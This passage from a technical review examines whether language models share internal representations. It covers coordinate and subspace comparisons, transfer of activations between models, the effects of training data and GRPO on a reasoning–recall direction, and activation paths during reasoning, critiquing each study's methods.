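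### Whether individual coordinates match

One study includes such a pair. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether single coordinates of the residual stream correspond between models. They gave 12 models the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate in one model, they found the best-correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences.

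They then rotated one model's activations at random and matched the coordinates again. A rotation leaves RSA and CKA unchanged but mixes the original coordinates. If those coordinates were arbitrary, the rotated ones should match just as well.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and the other models, original coordinates | 0.27 |
| The same, after a random rotation | 0.25 |
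| Two Pythia-160M models with different seeds, original coordinates | 0.30 |

Random rotations lowered the match in all 12 comparisons, so the coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary. But the drop was small, and about as large for the two Pythia seeds as for models from different families. Random rotations probably score as high as 0.25 because a few strong patterns, such as sentence length or topic, affect almost every coordinate under any rotation.

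A rotation chosen to maximize the match scored far higher than the original coordinates, so most of what the models share is in their overall geometry. If one coordinate of the residual stream responds to code in one model, there is little reason to expect a single counterpart in another. The small advantage of the original coordinates seems to develop mostly during training. In five sizes of Pythia, it averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

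### Answer directions that follow the benchmark

In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee compared only the directions that matter for answering questions. They studied 50 models from six families on three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and AGIEval (human exams). For each model and benchmark, they found a small subspace in which a linear classifier could pick out the correct answers. They compared these subspaces using Gram matrices, which contain the inner products among a set of vectors and so don't depend on the choice of axes.

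On the same benchmark, the subspaces of even models with unrelated architectures had a similarity of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, though those for benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat.

Some of the agreement could come from the labels, because Kim and Lee fitted every model's subspace to the same answers to the same questions. Two classifiers that both predict those answers well will arrange the questions similarly, even if they use different information to do it. Comparing against random subspaces doesn't control for this. A better baseline would be to assign random answers to the questions, fit a subspace in each model to those same answers, and compare the resulting subspaces.

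Some of the 50 models are fine-tuned or merged versions of others, so they aren't 50 independent cases. If the directions for MMLU and MedQA differ within one model, a reasoning–recall direction fitted to one set of benchmarks may not work on another.

### Using one model's activations in another

A more practical test is to convert one model's activations into another's and see whether the second model can use them. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from one model's last activations to another's, then passed the converted activations to the second model's unchanged output layer.

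Llama 3 8B answered 58 of 100 MMLU questions correctly on its own, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 70. When Qwen's activations were passed through Llama's output layer, the hybrid answered 68 correctly in one experiment and 70 in another. With Llama's activations and Qwen's output layer, it answered 48 and 58. The model that supplies the activations seems to do nearly all the computation needed to answer the question. Llama's output layer only has to turn the result into the letter A, B, C or D.

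Some hybrids could also write coherent text. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the quality of the text correlated strongly (0.898) with how often the two models divided a text into the same tokens. This makes sense because the output layer predicts tokens. If two models have similar vocabularies and predict similar continuations, their last activations contain much of the same information, even if they computed it differently.

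Gorbett and Jana found that maps between layers a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the models gave 0% accuracy. They conclude that only the last one or two layers are compatible. But as they describe the test, the converted activations went straight to the output layer, which is trained on the last layer's activations. The logit lens shows that a model's own middle-layer activations often decode to the wrong token too. A fairer test would insert the converted activations into the matching layer of the second model and run its remaining layers.

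An informal experiment posted on an online forum found much weaker transfer between models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It used a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. Models from different families scored at most about 0.2, while Llama 3.2's 1B and 3B versions reached about 0.9.

The author also fitted a map between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on 10,000 general texts and used it to transfer probes from one model to the other. The transferred probes detected sports news 71% of the time and toxic text 64%, but sentiment only at chance (50%). Between the two Llama models, the sports probe reached 97%, but those models share a tokenizer and a developer, so they are hardly independent.

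### Detecting concepts in a new model

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared models without fitting a map between them. They gave every model the same 300 reference prompts and described each new activation by its cosine similarity to each of that model's 300 reference activations. Each text therefore has 300 numbers, in the same order for every model.

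In one study, classifiers for ten concepts were trained on several models and then applied to a model family left out of the training. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the classifiers chose the right concept out of ten 83% of the time and had an average AUROC of 0.95 at separating the two sides of each concept. For Gemma, these figures fell to 16% and 0.74.

The classifiers may have been detecting which source an example came from. Kim and Han took their mathematics examples from GSM8K and the contrasting examples from non-mathematical MMLU-Pro questions. They took their factual examples from MMLU and the contrasting ones from an opinion survey. Excluding Gemma, AUROC averaged about 0.98 for the four concepts whose examples and contrasting examples came from different sources, and 0.92 for the six that used a single source.

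In the ten-way test, only gender bias and race bias came from the same benchmark, and the classifier often confused them. For Mistral, it correctly labeled all the gender examples but only 1% of the race examples. One would expect such errors if the classifier was recognizing the benchmark each example came from.

Kim and Han's method also used more information about the new model than it appears to. For each model, they chose the layer where the concept directions agreed best across model families. This required labeled examples from every model, including the one they later treated as new.

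Their steering results don't have the same problem with sources. They combined refusal directions from four other models and converted the result for use in Mistral. Mistral's refusal rate was 22 to 46 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, when they steered it strongly toward refusal than when they steered it equally strongly away. Steering along a random direction had little effect. Steering along the mathematics direction changed the style of the answers but didn't make them more accurate.

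### Why the transfer results differ

These experiments differed in what information had to transfer between models. Answering a multiple-choice question requires distinguishing between four letters, while generating open-ended text requires choosing the right token repeatedly. Recognizing a benchmark may require only detecting its typical vocabulary or layout. In a harder test, Usama and Chang used a probe trained on one model to predict whether another would answer correctly. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

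The amount and kind of text used to fit the map also matter. Gorbett and Jana's comparison of layers used about 1.55 million pairs of tokens, while the forum experiment used 10,000 texts. In another experiment, Gorbett and Jana mapped between models that turn texts into vectors. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, accuracy was 95–97% with the second model's own vectors. Accuracy barely fell for most pairs of models when they fitted the map on TREC questions, but dropped to 58–66% when they fitted it only on Wikipedia articles and film reviews.

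Model size and whether the models share a tokenizer probably explain some of the remaining differences. The forum experiment used small models from different families, and Gorbett and Jana's text generation also worked worst with such models.

### Testing for a shared reasoning–recall direction

Hong and colleagues found a reasoning–recall direction in models from four families. This does not show that the direction is the same in each, because two directions can separate the same questions for different reasons.

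Suppose two models each have two numbers in their activations, one for whether a question has numerals and one for whether it takes several steps to answer. In the training questions, these two properties always occur together.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals and several steps (reasoning) | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Neither (recall) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Numerals but only one fact to recall | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |

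The difference-of-means direction is (10, 1) in model A and (1, 10) in model B, and both separate the training questions perfectly. But they disagree on "Who was the 16th president of the United States?", which belongs in the last row. With the boundary halfway between the two training groups, model A's direction classifies the question as reasoning because it mainly tracks numerals, while model B's classifies it as recall because it mainly tracks steps.

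A direct test would carry model A's direction into model B. The researcher would first fit a map from B's activations to A's, using general text with no reasoning or recall labels:

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

The next step is to apply A's direction, r̂, to new questions that model B has read:

score = r̂ · (N h_B + c)

The boundary between reasoning and recall should also come from model A, so that the test uses none of B's labels. If the scores classify B's questions well, a linear probe can extract from B's activations the information that A's direction uses.

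The result needs to beat a classifier that uses only the words. On Nabi's questions, such a classifier was right 96% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The test therefore needs reasoning and recall questions from the same subjects and sources, with similar lengths and equally many numerals. It would also help to carry over a direction for something irrelevant, such as question length, to check that it doesn't do just as well.

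Even then, success would show only that B's activations contain the information, because B's own reasoning–recall direction could still be based on something else. The researcher should also compare the carried direction with B's own, question by question, on questions like the one about the 16th president, which contains a numeral but requires recall rather than reasoning. If the two directions also agree on these questions, and steering B along either one changes its answers in the same way, it would be reasonable to call them the same direction.

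## How training data and later training change the structure

Comparing finished models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, can't separate the effects of training data, architecture and random starting weights. Similarities between such models are also hard to explain, because the models may have learned from much of the same web text. Researchers can narrow down the causes by training models that differ in only one way, or by comparing a model before and after further training.

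### The same small model trained on stories or on code

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Five learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. The other 20 learned from code, with five each for Python, C, assembly (a readable form of a processor's instructions) and machine code written as hexadecimal digits. All 25 had the same tokenizer, training recipe and maximum number of training steps. Copies trained on the same kind of data differed mainly in their random seed.

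Parra then ran all the models on the same 243 English sentences and compared their activations using linear CKA. The table gives the average CKA score between seeds in layers 4 to 11, counting from 0. It also gives the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activations vary along. The ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the variance along each PCA direction.

| Training text | CKA between seeds | Highest participation ratio in any layer |
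|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.90 | 26 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3 |
| C | 0.81 | 30 |
| Python | 0.71 | 41 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 83 |

The participation ratios also determine the CKA score expected by chance. If the order of one model's sentences is shuffled, CKA averages √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the two models' ratios and n is the number of sentences. This average is at most about 0.11 for two story models and 0.17 for two Python models, so chance explains little of either score.

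Story models agreed much less with code models than with each other. The difference in CKA was 0.06 in layer 0 but about 0.39 from layer 4 on, where story and code models scored roughly 0.5. Two untrained networks scored 0.67. Training on the same stories therefore made models more alike than untrained ones, while training on different kinds of text made them less alike. Differences in training data may also partly explain why Usama and Chang found more agreement between untrained models than trained ones, since their trained models came from different developers.

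This is good evidence that training text is a cause of shared structure, because the architecture and tokenizer were the same throughout. It also suggests that large models from different companies may share structure partly because they were trained on similar text. On two of four benchmarks, the story models also predicted people's brain responses to sentences better than the code models did.

The main weakness is that the comparison used only English text. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, one model from each code group scored 53–55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while a story model scored 64%. The Python models may disagree on English because they never learned to process it well, and they might agree closely on Python. Testing all 25 models on Python files as well would show whether agreement depends on how familiar the text is.

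The score for machine code also calls for caution because those models' activations varied along only about three directions, so they may agree on something as simple as sentence length. The comparison included only two untrained networks, which makes the small gap between their score and Python's hard to interpret. The amount of repetition in training also differed. The models went through the Python files 6.8 times, and 64% of those files were exact duplicates, but they saw only about a third of the assembly.

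The C, assembly and machine-code collections contain the same functions, so they differ mainly in form. C and assembly models had a CKA of 0.62, the highest for any two kinds of code and not far below the 0.69 between assembly models with different seeds. Shared content could explain this, but so could shared vocabulary, because the assembly versions keep the C function names. Machine code has the same content without the names, and its models had lower CKA scores with both C and assembly models. This suggests that the shared names raised the score between C and assembly, although the machine-code models' few dimensions could also have lowered their scores.

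### What happens to the reasoning–recall direction after GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, often used for problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

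If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes in each step. Many versions also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint (a saved version of a model) trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Nabi ran both models on the 400 length-matched questions described earlier and fitted new directions at every layer of each.

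| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, before and after | 99.75%, 99.5% |
| Best probe AUROC, before and after | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cosine between old and new difference-of-means directions | 0.453 on average, 0.173 at lowest |
| Cosine between old and new probe directions | 0.445 on average, 0.173 at lowest |
| Cosine between old and new activations for the same question | 0.987 in the first layer, 0.489 in the last |

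A cosine of 0.453 is an angle of about 63 degrees. Random directions would be almost at right angles, so the old and new directions are still clearly related. The directions turned least in the earliest layers and most around layer 15.

The change in direction is more interesting than the groups remaining separable, which isn't surprising because the questions' words alone were nearly enough to tell them apart. Directions can also separate groups of texts in models that have barely been trained. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, reports AUROCs of about 0.9 for separating harmful from harmless prompts near the start of training.

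Nabi did not resample the questions to measure how much the directions would vary by chance. If chance alone had reduced the cosine from 1 to 0.45, each direction would have to be about 48 degrees from its true value. Directions that inaccurate would be unlikely to classify new questions almost perfectly, so sampling noise probably isn't the main explanation. But the turn may not be specific to reasoning. The activations as a whole changed a lot, and a direction for something irrelevant, such as question length, might have turned just as far. Nabi acknowledges that the study did not test this.

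### Whether the comparison starts from the right model

A more serious doubt is whether the GRPO checkpoint was trained from the model Nabi compared it with. Two Qwen models of this size have almost the same name. Qwen describes Qwen3-0.6B-Base as only pretrained, while the documentation page *Qwen3-0.6B* lists both pretraining and post-training for the other model. The checkpoint's page, *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, gives Qwen3-0.6B as the starting point.

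Nabi calls the comparison model "base" and ran it with a custom implementation, but doesn't say which of the two sets of weights it used. The page for a checkpoint from Nabi's own software project, Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, calls Qwen3-0.6B the base model, so the comparison plausibly used the right weights. If it used Qwen3-0.6B-Base instead, the measured change includes all of Qwen's post-training as well as GRPO. Other kinds of post-training may change a model more. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025), for example, argues that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, replaces them.

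The size of the change is another reason to check the starting weights. According to the model card, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K's test questions only from 56.3% to 60.7%, yet the two models' last-layer activations were very different. Different starting weights or a difference in how Nabi ran the two models could explain this. Measuring how far the checkpoint's activations are from those of each Qwen model would probably show which one it was trained from, since the true starting point should be closer.

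Xia and colleagues found almost no rotation in their own training runs, where they knew the starting weights. They recomputed the last-layer direction during training, and by the end it had turned 5.75 degrees in Qwen3-1.7B and 4.86 degrees in Qwen3-4B. The original direction still classified the models' activations about as accurately after training.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Xia and colleagues looked only at the last layer, while the largest rotations in Nabi's comparison were in the middle layers. They also used larger models and a very low learning rate, and other GRPO runs could change a model more. But their result is better evidence of GRPO's own effect, because they followed the same model throughout.

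### What a fixed direction has to do in DiRL

The stability of the direction matters for DiRL, the method that Xia and colleagues built on GRPO. DiRL fits the reasoning–recall direction once, before training, and uses it to sort the model's answers into "reasoning-aligned" and "memorization-aligned" groups. It then changes each answer's reward:

reasoning-aligned: new reward = r + λν

memorization-aligned: new reward = r − λν

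Here r is the original reward of 1 or −1, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The novelty score ν runs from 0 to 1 and is high if training on the answer would change the model differently from training on the reasoning-aligned answers. If the answer is itself reasoning-aligned, it is compared with the other answers in that group.

With λ = 1.5, which gave the best results, DiRL can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. A wrong answer in the reasoning-aligned group can receive −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a correct answer in the other group can receive 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It therefore matters a great deal that the direction sorts answers properly.

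The old direction may still separate the two groups after rotation if scores along it vary little within each group. If the old and new difference-of-means directions have a cosine of 0.45, the gap between the groups' average scores is 45% as wide along the old direction as along the new one. Nabi didn't test the old direction on the new activations, so we can't tell from the low cosine how many questions that direction would misclassify.

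DiRL can also misgroup answers when the direction is stable. It compares each answer's raw score with zero, so if training shifts all the activations along the direction, answers can change groups. Periodically recomputing the direction and the midpoint between the groups would address both problems, and would only require running the model on the labeled questions again.

After training with DiRL, Qwen3-4B solved 18.3% of AIME 2025 problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.4% after ordinary GRPO and 15.6% after the best alternative. But none of the four ablations that Xia and colleagues report replaces the direction with a random one, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the direction being related to reasoning.

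### The same readout with opposite effects on code

Later training can also change how a model responds to a prompt without making the prompt harder to identify from the model's activations. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) gave four small code models programming problems with and without the comment "# Think step by step before implementing". Adding this comment is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems each model solved.

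| Model | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7% | 65.9% |

The comment significantly helped the Qwen base model and harmed its tuned version, while neither DeepSeek result was statistically significant. Yet in all four models, a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of prompt with over 90% accuracy from the first layer and 100% by about the fourth.

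The probe had an easy task because every chain-of-thought prompt contained the same extra comment line. Ghoshal and colleagues also don't mention testing it on held-out prompts. They had 1,328 prompts and at least 1,536 numbers per activation, so a linear probe could have fitted almost any labels. The probe would probably work on new prompts too, but only because it could detect the comment.

The researchers conclude that the same internal signal leads to opposite behavior, depending on how the model was trained. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that two models can make the same separation and still respond differently. The researchers didn't compare the directions that the probes found in the base and tuned models, so the signal may not be the same. The models also differed in prompt format as well as instruction tuning, since the tuned models received prompts in a chat format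 and the base models received plain text.

Part of the harm came from the limit of 512 tokens per answer. The comment made the tuned Qwen model write 112 more tokens on average, and the share of answers cut off before the code was complete rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that these cutoffs explain about a third of the drop in accuracy. The comment had no significant effect on accuracy in larger tuned Qwen models (−0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and +2.4 points at 14 billion).

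### How activations move while a model reasons

Most of the directions discussed so far come from activations at the end of the prompt. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, instead recorded activations at every tenth token while models worked on a problem. They compared six models trained to write long chains of thought against instruction-tuned models from the same families. Most of the six had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, not through reinforcement learning.

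The recorded activations form a path through activation space. The researchers measured how straight the path is by dividing the distance between its first and last points by its total length. They call this ratio directness, and it equals 1 for a perfectly straight path.

Directness falls as answers get longer, even if nothing else changes. A random walk of N equal steps typically ends about √N steps from where it began, so its directness is about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Since models write more on harder problems, their paths on those problems will usually look less direct. To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues used a regression to predict each model's directness from the logarithm of answer length. They then correlated the residuals with problem difficulty, estimated from the success rates of 32 models.

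| Problems | Reasoning-trained models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

These are median correlations after the correction. Before it, the median for reasoning-trained models on programming problems was −0.73, so length had reversed the apparent relationship. After the correction, harder programming problems produced more direct paths in all six reasoning-trained models, but not in the typical instruction-tuned model. The groups differed less on mathematics and hardly at all on the logic puzzles.

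The result for programming depends partly on how one corrects for length. Using 1/√N instead of the logarithm ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96), but comparing only problems with answers of similar length gave a ranking closer to the reverse (−0.62). The second method makes fewer assumptions about how length affects directness, so the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. Gjølbye and colleagues report that reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models still differed under every correction they tried, though by varying amounts.

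The programming result also provides little evidence about how models represent code itself. For reasoning-trained models, the paths cover the thinking section, and for the others they cover the text before the first block of code. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen baseline, that text was typically only the first 38% of the output. The result therefore mostly compares how models reason about a program before writing it, and the two groups' texts may differ in kind as well as length.

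Linear probes didn't show the same difference between the groups. They predicted a programming problem's difficulty from activations at the end of the prompt about equally well in the reasoning-trained models and the others. Steering along the difficulty direction also didn't change the paths in proportion to the steering strength. If the programming result holds up, further training can change how a model's activations develop during an answer in a way that a direction fitted to activations from the question wouldn't capture.
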